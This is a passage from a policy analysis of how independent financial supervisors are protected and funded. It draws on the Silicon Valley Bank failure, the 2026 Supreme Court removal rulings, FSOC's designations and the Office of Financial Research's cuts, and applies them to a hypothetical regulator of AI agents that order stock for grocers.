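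It is harder to judge whether the committee resists a government that wants looser rules. In November 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, sent it a new remit that put more weight on economic growth. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for the capital that banks need from 14% to 13% of their risk-weighted assets. It gave technical reasons, including changes in how banks measure risk. The remit may not have influenced the decision. Outsiders can't tell from the two documents, though they would know even less if the Chancellor had made her request privately.

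The Bank of England Levy has funded the Bank's monetary policy and financial stability work since March 2024. Before then, banks had to leave interest-free deposits with the Bank, which invested them and used the income to cover its costs. After years of low interest rates, that income was no longer enough. The levy recovers the Bank's actual costs, and each bank or building society above a size threshold pays a share based on its liabilities. Separate fees fund the supervision of individual banks. Parliament does not vote on the levy money each year. A formula sets the shares, so no bank can pay less by complaining about a decision, and there are enough payers that the Bank does not depend much on any one of them. Both protections would be weaker for a levy on AI firms if three or four companies paid most of it.

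### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve is at least as well protected. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, it writes its own rules within the law, and it pays for itself out of the interest on its bonds and passes any surplus to the Treasury. When it made heavy losses after 2022, it booked them against future profits instead of asking Congress for money. Bade and Parkin still gave it only 2 out of 4 for financial independence, because the government decides the governors' salaries and what happens to the profits. Their finding that budgets don't affect inflation probably does not apply to supervision, because a committee can set interest rates with a modest staff, but examining banks takes thousands of people.

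The Fed was one of the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology firms. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning, when the authorities closed the bank, they had asked for about $100 billion more. The two sums together were about 85% of its deposits. A second bank failed that weekend, and the government guaranteed all deposits at both to stop the run from spreading.

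In its own review, published seven weeks later, the Fed blamed the bank's managers first but also severely criticised itself. Supervisors had seen many of the problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 examiners criticised how it managed the risk of a run but still rated that management satisfactory. They noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in several yearly examinations but did not decide to make a formal finding until late 2022. According to the review, supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus when they should have acted.

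The Fed showed this forbearance despite having secure terms and its own money. Its independence neither made its examiners quick nor kept politics out. The review puts part of the blame on a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and part on the Fed's own change of policy in the same years. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. Appointing governors who preferred lighter supervision was enough to bring this about, without any president dismissing anyone.

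Michael Barr, who led the review, was the Fed's head of supervision under President Biden, and he was criticising his predecessor's policy. Michelle Bowman, another governor, objected that the review was the work of a single board member. But the open findings and the late ratings don't depend on anyone's view of the 2018 law.

Congress had already tried to solve this problem with a rule. In 1991, after supervisors had let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s at great cost to taxpayers, it passed a law that requires supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital falls, up to closing it. The law applies Kydland and Prescott's advice to supervision. The rule was never triggered at Silicon Valley Bank, because official capital ratios did not count losses on bonds that the bank meant to hold until they matured. At the end of 2022 those losses were about $15 billion, against equity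 of about $16 billion, yet the bank was officially well capitalised until the week it failed.

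## The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on dismissing the heads of US agencies

A new American supervisor of AI agents probably couldn't offer its heads secure terms. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down the rule that commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, could be dismissed only for cause. The same reasoning threatens this protection at most agencies of that kind. *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, kept the protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, which had been slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank even though its governors had secure terms.

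### The rule of 1935 and its decline

In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission who had publicly attacked the agency's work. Humphrey was two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his lost pay.

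In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for William Humphrey's estate. The justices reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission had no share in the president's executive power, because it filled in the details of a general law, rather like a legislature, and judged whether companies had broken that law, rather like a court. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to dismiss its members. Over the following decades Congress created dozens of agencies on this model, including ones for energy, nuclear power, product safety and labour relations. Most have several members, often from both parties, who serve fixed terms.

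For-cause protection made a commissioner who was close to industry as hard to dismiss as one who stood up to it. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey seems to have owed his seat to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties with timber companies that a commission investigation had embarrassed.

The Court later narrowed the rule. In *Seila Law* (2020), it ended for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it did the same for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

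President Trump went further in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House before publication. It also lets the White House budget office adjust how the agencies spend their money, and requires their staff to follow the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision and regulation of financial institutions, so the White House claims a right to review a Fed rule on bank capital but not a decision on interest rates.

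The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with for-cause protection since his second term began. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

### Which powers belong to the president

In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The lower courts sided with Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* covered the same job. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings by six votes to three.

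Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, starts from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president cannot carry out every law alone and needs officers to act for him. Roberts concludes that a president can answer to the voters for those officers only if he can dismiss them. He also cites the First Congress, which in 1789 wrote the laws for the first government departments on the assumption that the president could dismiss their heads.

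He counts three of the commission's powers as executive:

1. It writes rules that bind companies, for example on which business practices are unfair or deceptive.
2. It investigates companies, judges cases itself and issues orders backed by fines.
3. It sues companies in federal court and chooses which remedies to ask for. Its recent cases include a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

In 1935 the Court described such work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts abandons those labels and writes that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties.

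Roberts also doubts that independent agencies were ever independent. He argues that a commission that does not need to please the president often pays more attention to Congress, and quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. His argument has merit for any supervisor that depends on an annual appropriation.

The ruling overturns whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, but Congress may still create independent bodies that use no executive power, such as those that investigate and report to it. The majority did not settle the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or of the Federal Reserve "to the extent that" it follows the tradition of the country's early national banks. The Congressional Research Service adds that the justices did not decide whether Congress can still protect officials below an agency head from dismissal. When the Court strikes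 down a limit on dismissal, it usually leaves the agency and all its powers in place.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputes the history. The Constitution does not mention a presidential power to dismiss officials, and she reads the 1789 debate as being about whether the Senate had to agree to dismissals, not whether Congress could limit the grounds for them.

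Sotomayor's strongest argument is that, in practice, an agency's other safeguards stop working without for-cause protection. The law allows one party at most three of the Federal Trade Commission's five seats, but a president can get round this by dismissing everybody from the other party, as Trump did. A long fixed term also gives little protection if the president can end it at any time. Sotomayor fears that presidents will then use agencies to punish their enemies and reward their friends. Gorsuch voted with the majority but shares some of this fear. He doubts that a company out of favour with the White House could survive a rule from one agency, a hearing at another and a prosecution for a new offence created by a third.

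The majority answers that voters know whom to blame. But voters can hold a president to account for a dismissal only if they hear about it and care. Few people would decide their vote on the dismissal of a product-safety commissioner, because a presidential election covers so many other issues.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom the president can dismiss at will, accused Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she became a Federal Reserve governor. Her term as governor ran until 2038. Trump publicly demanded her resignation and a few days later sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. A federal judge ordered that Cook keep her post while she challenged the dismissal, and the Supreme Court voted five to four against suspending that order.

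Roberts again wrote for the majority. He held that courts can review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, and that the president must first tell her the charges and let her answer them, though perhaps only in writing. He rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The threshold is substantial, and it depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to her job. Otherwise, a president could use any mistake as a pretext, and a governor would have that risk in mind whenever she voted.

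The government had not argued that the Fed's for-cause protection was unconstitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas raised the point in his dissent, and Roberts answered it with history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. Congress responded by creating a national bank whose directors were accountable only to its private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States (1791) was run the same way, and the president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank (1816). Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal in 1832, and the country went through five major financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Roberts concluded that the founders meant to keep monetary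 policy away from politicians, and that the Fed continues their arrangement. Economists later gave a reason for such an arrangement, which is that policymakers are tempted to break promises of low inflation.

The decision is less firm than it seems. The justices decided only whether to suspend a lower court's order while the case continued. Before anyone had established the facts, they had to judge whether the government was likely to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the lower courts still have to decide whether Trump had good cause. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to a full-length opinion on such a thin record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the constitutional question lay outside the case, and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Thomas would have avoided the question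 or, failing that, struck the protection down.

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three votes for Cook came from the justices who would also have protected the Federal Trade Commission. Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Fed's constitutional position "should remain settled", but replacing one justice could reopen the question.

The Fed's powers over banks are a further weakness. It writes rules for banks, examines them and can seek fines of up to $1 million a day, and these powers look executive under the test in *Slaughter*. In her dissent, Sotomayor asks what would happen if Congress gave the Fed functions that the early banks never had, a question the majority did not answer. The governors who set interest rates also supervise banks, and for-cause protection currently covers them in both roles. But Executive Order 14215 already treats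 the two roles differently, and a future court could too.

### An AI supervisor that gives orders

A supervisor dealing with the grocers' ordering agents would write a rule capping the size of orders, tell the model's maker to suspend its agents, and sue if the company refused. Roberts calls these three powers executive. The courts would almost certainly strike down any for-cause protection Congress gave the supervisor's heads.

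*Cook* is unlikely to help a supervisor for AI agents. The Congressional Research Service says courts may look for a precedent from the founding era before allowing another exception, and in July 2026 it described the Fed as the only exception so far. A lawyer could argue that a supervisor guarding against financial collapse belongs to the tradition of the early banks, since Roberts discusses the panics that followed those banks' end. This argument might work for a supervisor of agents that trade or make payments, but not for a supervisor of agents that order milk.

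If a court struck down the protection against dismissal, the supervisor would probably keep its powers, so Congress could set out to create an independent supervisor and end up with one that the president controls. Congress would struggle to take the powers back. Gorsuch points out that it can delegate a power by a simple majority, but the president can veto a law that takes the power away, and overriding a veto needs two-thirds of both houses. Congress could write into the original law that the powers lapse if a court removes the protection. But then any company facing an order from the supervisor would have a strong reason to challenge the protection, because winning would also end the supervisor's power over it.

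Presidential control can make a supervisor slower or faster to act. The cautious official in the first section bore half the blame for an unpopular order and a tenth of the blame for a disaster, so she waited until a disaster was 5% likely. If the company has allies in the White House and she might lose her job for issuing an order, her share of the blame for an order might rise to 0.8, and she would wait until a disaster was 8% likely. If the president instead fears a disaster before an election and would dismiss her for waiting, her share of the blame for a disaster might rise to 0.3, and she would act at about 1.7%, which is closer to the 1% that would be best for the public. The danger from the agents is the same in both cases, so the difference in when she acts comes from the president's attitude toward the company.

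### What Congress could still do

Congress can still set procedures for an agency. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for a decision. A quorum could easily backfire here, because a president who wanted the supervisor to leave a company alone could dismiss three of the supervisor's five members, and the other two would be unable to act. It would be better to require a large majority only for lifting an order. For example, three of the five members could vote to suspend an agent, but restoring it would take four votes. A president could still replace the members, but the Senate would have to approve each new one, and the order would stand in the meantime. The Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies, though it might be less willing to accept one that Congress had designed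 to weaken the power of dismissal.

Congress could also try to protect the engineers who test the models from dismissal, and require them to publish their results. A president could still dismiss an agency head who acted on a finding, but the public would know what the finding was. It is uncertain whether the engineers' protection would survive. Sotomayor sees nothing in the majority's reasoning that limits it to top officials, and Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule makes it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more government posts.

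Congress could give the job of supervising AI agents to the Federal Reserve's governors, who have for-cause protection. Housing a separate agency within the Fed would not be enough, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System and its director still lost his protection. The governors would have to sign the orders themselves. The first company to challenge an order would argue that a Fed that regulates software no longer resembles the early national banks. A court that agreed might take away only the new power, or it might end the governors' protection and expose interest rates to political pressure. That is a large risk to take with monetary policy, and the Fed has no expertise in markets such as groceries. The Fed might be better suited to the narrower job of supervising agents in banking and payments, which is closer to its existing work.

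The Court expressly allows Congress to create independent bodies that help it with its own work. An advisory body of this kind could give its members secure terms, run drills and publish warnings, much as the European Systemic Risk Board does. For example, it could report that most grocers in a city use the same AI model and that the model has no cap on orders. Wholesalers and insurers might then insist on a cap, but the model's maker could ignore the report. It is also unclear how far the body could force companies to hand over data.

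An advisory body would depend on Congress for its money. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science and technology from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped the office's funding and the office closed. An advisory body would be more useful if the law required a government department to reply publicly to each warning, as the British Treasury's remit requires the Financial Policy Committee to give its reasons.

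The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss the heads of an AI regulator without cause. *Slaughter* is about limits that Congress imposes, so it doesn't stop a president from accepting a limit voluntarily. But such a promise has the weakness that Kydland and Prescott identified, because the president who makes it will later want to break it.

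The Watergate affair shows that such a promise can be broken and still have an effect. In 1973 the attorney general issued a regulation that protected the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, from dismissal except for extraordinary improprieties. When Cox insisted on obtaining President Nixon's tape recordings, Nixon had him dismissed. A federal court later ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return. After a public outcry, Nixon accepted a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and promised not to dismiss him without broad agreement from congressional leaders. Nixon kept this promise, and Jaworski obtained the tapes. Barro and Gordon's model of reputation would predict this, because breaking the promise again would have harmed Nixon more than it helped him. Dismissing an AI supervisor over grocery software would cause much less of an outcry, and the promise would end with the president who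 made it.

Another country could set up an AI supervisor, since the American Constitution does not limit what other countries can do. Britain, for example, could give the supervisor terms as secure as those of the Financial Policy Committee's outside members. The supervisor could give orders to any company selling agents in Britain, including American companies, and a company that ran one model for all its customers might find it simplest to apply a British cap everywhere. But the supervisor could not suspend agents that serve American grocers, and a US president who couldn't dismiss its head could still threaten Britain with tariffs.

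## The Financial Stability Oversight Council: a systemic body chaired by the Treasury Secretary

The United States had a systemic body under the president's influence long before the rulings of June 2026. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis, and made the Treasury Secretary its chair. The council monitors the whole financial system and can place individual companies under stricter supervision. It has done so with four companies outside banking, none of which is still under that supervision.

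### How Congress built the council

In 2008 no federal agency was responsible for the financial system as a whole. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage debt to banks around the world, while the agency that oversaw its parent company specialised in savings banks. When AIG ran out of cash that September, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $180 billion.

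The council has ten voting members. Nine are the Treasury Secretary, the chair of the Fed and the heads of seven other agencies, which cover banks, credit unions, securities, derivatives, mortgage finance and consumer finance. The tenth is an insurance expert whom the president appoints for six years. That seat appears to be empty, since nobody filled it at the meetings of December 2025 or of March, July and September 2026. Several state regulators and the director of the council's research office are nonvoting members.

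Most of the council's powers are advisory. It can recommend that an agency tighten its rules, and the agency must then do so or explain in writing why it won't. The council's power to designate companies is much stronger. If it finds that a nonbank financial company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, it can put the company under the Fed's supervision. The Fed then sets standards for the company's capital, cash reserves and plans for an orderly failure.

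A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the chair. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes, one of them the Treasury Secretary's. The Secretary can block a designation alone, whereas it would take four of the other members to do so. Removing a designation takes the same majority, again including the chair, so a Secretary could in principle keep a company under supervision when every other member wanted to release it. In practice, the veto mostly prevents new designations, because every company starts without one.

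President Trump used the chair's position in this way in April 2017, when he ordered a review of the designation process and told his Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, not to vote for any new designation until it was finished, except in an emergency. That instruction was enough to stop the council from making new designations, whatever the other agency heads thought. On Britain's Financial Policy Committee, by contrast, the Treasury's representative has no vote. *Slaughter* has since given the president more influence over some of the council's other members, though not over the Fed chair.

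The council could not designate an AI developer, no matter how many banks used its models, because the law covers only companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from finance or hold at least 85% of their assets in it. A separate power covers payment and clearing systems. In 2019 two members of Congress asked the council to use that power on the largest cloud-computing companies, but it has not done so.

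### Four companies and a lawsuit

The council made all four designations within a year and a half, under President Obama and his Treasury Secretary, Jacob Lew.

| Company | Designated | Vote | How the label ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | No dissent | The council removed it in September 2017, by 6 votes to 3 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | No dissent | The council removed it in June 2016, after the company had shrunk |
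| Prudential | September 2013 | 7 to 2 | The council removed it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | 9 to 1 | A court struck it down in March 2016, and the council dropped its appeal in January 2018 |

The council mainly worried that the three insurers could face something like a bank run. Customers can often cash in life insurance and annuities early. If many customers lost trust in an insurer at once, it would have to sell bonds quickly, and the fall in prices would hurt everyone else who held similar bonds. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, depended on short-term loans from investors such as money-market funds. If those investors had stopped lending, the company would have had to cut off credit to thousands of medium-sized businesses.

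Roy Woodall, who held the insurance seat, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife. He objected that the council's scenarios showed a poor understanding of insurance and of how states deal with failing insurers. Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, also voted against designating Prudential. The only voting member appointed for his insurance expertise was therefore outvoted both times, a risk for any council whose members each know one part of a system.

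GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. After General Electric sold most of the business and greatly reduced its short-term borrowing, the council removed the designation while Obama was still president. General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell, but it shed the designation by removing most of the risk, as a supervisor would want.

MetLife, the largest American life insurer, fought instead. It learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of the council's review, and the designation followed 17 months later. It sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, threw the designation out. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) list her three grounds:

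1. The council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble.
2. It had not shown clearly enough, or in numbers, how MetLife's distress would come to threaten the financial system.
3. It had not considered what designation would cost MetLife.

A supervisor of AI agents could face the same objections. If it suspended the grocers' ordering agents, the model's maker would ask a court to consider how likely a mass ordering error was, how many shops would have run short of milk and whether the supervisor had counted the maker's lost sales. Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative numbers would be weak evidence. Court review is an essential check on a body that can suspend a company's product, but it encourages the supervisor to wait, because the evidence is thinnest when acting would be least disruptive. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying in law what the supervisor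 must prove before it acts.

The Obama administration appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in October 2016 but had not ruled when the presidency changed. In January 2018, the council and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, so the judgment stood without a higher court ruling on whether it was correct.

The council had released AIG four months earlier, partly because the company had roughly halved in size since 2007. Janet Yellen, whom Obama had chosen to lead the Fed, voted for release, and the three votes against came from other agency heads he had appointed. Prudential, the last company with the label, was no smaller than when the council designated it, and the biggest change was in the council's judgment of the risk.

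### Guidance that changes with the president

Dodd-Frank specifies little about the procedure for designation, so the council describes its approach in published guidance, which it can rewrite by a simple majority. Readers can compare the versions using the December 2025 minutes and FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026), which cover a meeting in March.

| Guidance | President | Where the council starts | Harm that counts as a threat | Estimates likelihood of distress? | Weighs costs and benefits? |
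|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | Individual firms | "Significant" damage to the economy | Yes, in the court's reading | No |
| 2019 | Trump | Activities across the market | "Severe" damage to the economy | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Biden | No fixed order | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | No | No |
| 2026 (proposal) | Trump | Activities across the market | "Severe" damage to the economy | Yes | Yes |

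Every rewrite since 2012 has followed a change of party in the White House. The council's climate work also changed with the party in power. It set up two committees on climate-related financial risk under Biden, and Sierra Club's *Trump's Treasury Secretary Abandons Climate Risk Oversight at Great Cost to Americans* (2025) reports that it voted to end both on 10 September 2025.

Party control of the White House explains only part of the council's record. The 2019 guidance addressed objections that a judge had raised while Obama was in office. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed under Trump and Biden, was a member of the council through the changes of 2019 and 2023 and supported the 2026 proposal, including its very high bar for designation. The council has designated no company since 2014, even though Biden's appointees made designation easier. Lack of time may be part of the reason. Trump's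 first council and Biden's each finished their guidance almost three years into a four-year term, leaving just over a year to use it, and the last stage of MetLife's review alone took 17 months.

The 2026 proposal had support from industry and from every member who voted on it. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and groups representing asset managers and hedge funds had asked the Treasury Secretary in the summer of 2025 to repeal Biden's version. One of the members voting, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks, had helped MetLife as a private lawyer during its designation. He called the government's treatment of the company one of the worst abuses of power he had seen in his career. He disclosed this experience at the meeting, and it doesn't make him wrong, but he would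 now help judge the next company in MetLife's position.

In July 2026 the council was still finalising a replacement for its 2023 guidance after reading the public comments, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026) records no vote on the guidance at the September meeting, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The 2023 guidance therefore still seems to apply, though the council is unlikely to use it because it is so sceptical of designation.

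The result of the cost-benefit test depends heavily on the company's probability of failure, which nobody knows. Suppose that supervising a company would cost 10 and would halve a loss of 1,000 if the company failed. The expected benefit is 500 times the probability of failure, so supervision is worth its cost once that probability passes 2%. An analyst who thinks it is 1% will reject the designation, and one who thinks it is 3% will support it. Large insurers fail too rarely for past failures to show which estimate is right, and markets can be badly wrong. AIG still had a double-A credit rating on the morning of 15 September 2008, the day before its rescue.

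If the council instead only has to assume that a company fails and consider the consequences, almost any large company looks dangerous. A supervisor of AI agents could partly avoid this problem by measuring what it can test, such as how many shops would lose their deliveries if a model failed, and asking legislators to set the probability at which it must act.

The preference for regulating activities rather than firms has more in its favor. Travis Hill, the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, argued that designating firms inevitably means "picking winners and losers". A cap on order sizes for every grocery agent would avoid this, and would also limit agents that copy one another without sharing a model. But an existing regulator would have to impose the cap. The council can turn to the securities regulator or the bank regulators, whereas nobody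 supervises grocers' ordering agents. This approach would also be slow to address a fault in one company's model, because the council would consider designating a firm only if regulating its activities could not, or did not, deal with the risk.

The proposal also adds an "off-ramp". Before designating a company, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. This would have suited GE Capital, but a company that expected a friendlier administration after the next election might use the off-ramp to gain time.

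### What the council does about AI

Under Biden, the council first listed AI as a vulnerability in the financial system in its 2023 annual report. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who has also been involved in a plan for an AI watchdog, has put more weight on adoption. He told the council's December 2025 meeting that a short-sighted focus on "safety at all costs" could keep finance from using the technology fully, and urged the agencies to remove rules that might discourage experiments.

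The council's AI working group helps the agencies use AI in their own supervision, looks for rules that hinder banks and other financial firms from using AI responsibly, and assesses what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. Between March and May 2026, the council and the Treasury also held the AI Innovation Series, four roundtables with industry on strategy, efficiency, cybersecurity and financial stability. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) describes the series as part of carrying out a presidential order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Christina Skinner, the official who runs the council's work, said there that firms' reluctance to innovate could itself become a risk to stability. She is right in some cases, such as when a bank is slow to adopt better defences against hackers.

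The last roundtable was on financial stability. According to the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), the firms asked for clear and flexible rules that would be no stricter for AI than for people. Some wanted supervisors to count a bank's effective use of AI in its favour. They also asked regulators to start a discussion about who is liable when an AI agent buys something. Gould noted that revised guidance on how banks should check their models was not meant to apply to generative or agentic AI, so banks cannot rely on it when they use agents.

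Treasury's account of that meeting covers productivity, jobs, geopolitical competition and shortages of energy and hardware, but not the danger that many firms' agents might fail together. The council's own meetings have covered other AI-related risks to finance. In March 2026, its staff described how AI agents could help criminals automate fraud, and its committee on systemic risk recommended watching the growing debts of the companies that build data centres. The council has so far published no rule or recommendation on AI agents from this work, and the roundtables were meant to inform recommendations on barriers to innovation.

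### The Office of Financial Research

A council of busy agency heads needs staff who can monitor the whole system. Dodd-Frank created the Office of Financial Research to collect data for the council and study risks, and gave it some of the protections of an independent body. Its director is supposed to serve for six years after Senate confirmation, and can testify to Congress without clearing the text with the administration. The office can demand data from financial companies. It recently began collecting data on a type of short-term loan between financial firms, which let regulators see more than $5 trillion of lending for the first time. A supervisor of AI agents would need to collect similar data to find out which shops depend on which model.

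FSOC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Information* explains that a levy on certain large bank holding companies and any non-bank companies under Fed supervision pays for both the office and the council. The office therefore doesn't need an annual appropriation, so Congress can't punish it through a yearly budget vote. But the Treasury Secretary sets the schedule of charges, with the approval of the council he chairs. The office is also part of his department, and by law its director consults him on the budget.

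That consultation is a safeguard only if the office has a director with some job security. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research* notes that the last confirmed director left in 2022 and that the Senate did not confirm Biden's nominee. By December 2025, Lincoln Foran, a recent arrival, was "performing the duties of the Director". In March 2026, he told the staff that large layoffs were coming. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the office attributed the layoffs to the Treasury's decision to shrink the office's budget.

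The Office of Financial Research had 205 employees in January 2025, according to Kutler (2026), in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*, and many left that year under a government-wide offer of paid leave followed by resignation. The office plans to have 72 employees in 2026 and 2027, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, with its data centre shrinking from 29 staff to 10. It expects to spend about $23.5 million in 2026 on the one-off costs of cutting staff, such as severance pay, which is nearly as much as a year's pay and benefits for those who remain.

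The savings go to the banks that fund the office, not to taxpayers. The charge on those banks falls from $94 million in 2025 to a planned $52 million in 2027. A lack of funds did not force the layoffs. The office expects to have about $61 million in hand at the end of 2027, roughly a year's spending, partly because it collects some of each year's money in advance.

Staffing here has also changed with the presidency. The office shrank from 210 employees to 152 during fiscal year 2018, in Trump's first term, and lost another 40 posts soon afterwards. It grew again under Biden. The council's own budget, which its chair proposes and a majority of members adopts, fell from $14.8 million for 2025 to $9.3 million for 2027.

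The charge protected the office from Congress's yearly budget vote, but not from the Treasury, which had more control over it to begin with. Congress could also still change the law. In 2025, Republicans tried to close the office through a large budget bill, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, disallowed the provision. In January 2026, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, proposed a bill that would instead give the director sole control of the budget and set minimum levels of money and staff, according to Congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). The minimums would be more useful than sole control, which would do little to protect the office if the director is an acting official whom the administration picked to make the cuts.

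### The case for a Treasury chair

Designating a company can cost it a lot of money, so it is reasonable to want voters to be able to hold someone accountable for the decision. The Treasury Secretary works for an elected president, goes through Senate confirmation and presents the council's annual report to Congress. Roberts made this argument in *Slaughter*, and it is stronger here than for a little-known product-safety commissioner because voters punish governments for financial crises. A Secretary might therefore bear more of the blame for a disaster than the cautious official in the first section did.

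But if a crisis comes once every 43 years, the chance that one starts during a four-year presidential term is only about 9%, so a Secretary has much the same reason to wait as that official. The four designations show that a Secretary can push for action anyway, but Lew did so when memories of AIG's rescue were fresh. An AI council set up before any comparable disaster would not have that advantage.

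A Treasury chair can also get rival agencies to cooperate. Regulators protect their own authority, and the Treasury can get the Fed or the securities regulator to share data or join an exercise more easily than the head of a small agency can. The Treasury hosted an exercise for several agencies on a geopolitical crisis in 2026, and agency heads or their deputies regularly attend the council's meetings. AI agents cross more regulatory boundaries than banks do. The milk shortage involved retail, wholesale and payments, and somebody senior would have to bring their regulators together.

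Seniority can also be used to silence a regulator. In 1998, before the council existed, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the small agency that oversees derivatives, asked for comments on whether to regulate privately traded derivatives more closely. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, all members of a working group led by the Treasury, publicly opposed the agency's chair, Brooksley Born. Congress stopped her agency from acting, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation. AIG's losses in 2008 came largely from such contracts. The other members of a council need a way to put a warning on the public record even when the chair disagrees, as Woodall did with his dissents.

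The Treasury's access to public money is harder to replace. A supervisor that suspends a model used by shops and clinics might need to pay for staff to do the work by hand for a few days, and a minister can find money for that much faster than an independent agency. But the minister doesn't need a veto over the suspension itself. When the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the boards of the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first had to recommend it, each by a two-thirds majority, and the Treasury Secretary then decided after consulting the president. That procedure comes from a 1991 banking law and doesn't involve the council. Legislators could similarly let an AI supervisor decide alone whether to suspend a model, and require the minister's approval only for spending public money on the consequences.

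## Budgets inside and outside Congress's control: the regulators of Fannie Mae and of consumer finance

The Treasury could shrink the Office of Financial Research without a vote in Congress. Two better-known American regulators allow a more direct comparison of funding sources. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) charged the firms it supervised, but could spend the money only if Congress approved the amount each year. Fannie Mae, one of those firms, put pressure on OFHEO through a senator who controlled its budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve without yearly approval from Congress, but it nearly ran out of money when the president's appointee declined to request any.

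### A small regulator for two very large firms

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, which can then lend the money again. They keep some of the loans, bundle the rest into securities, and promise to repay the securities' buyers if homeowners default. In the 1990s private shareholders owned both companies, but Congress had created them, and investors expected the government to rescue them if they failed. They could therefore borrow cheaply and grow fast with little capital. The law required capital of only 2.5% of the assets on their books and 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed for others.

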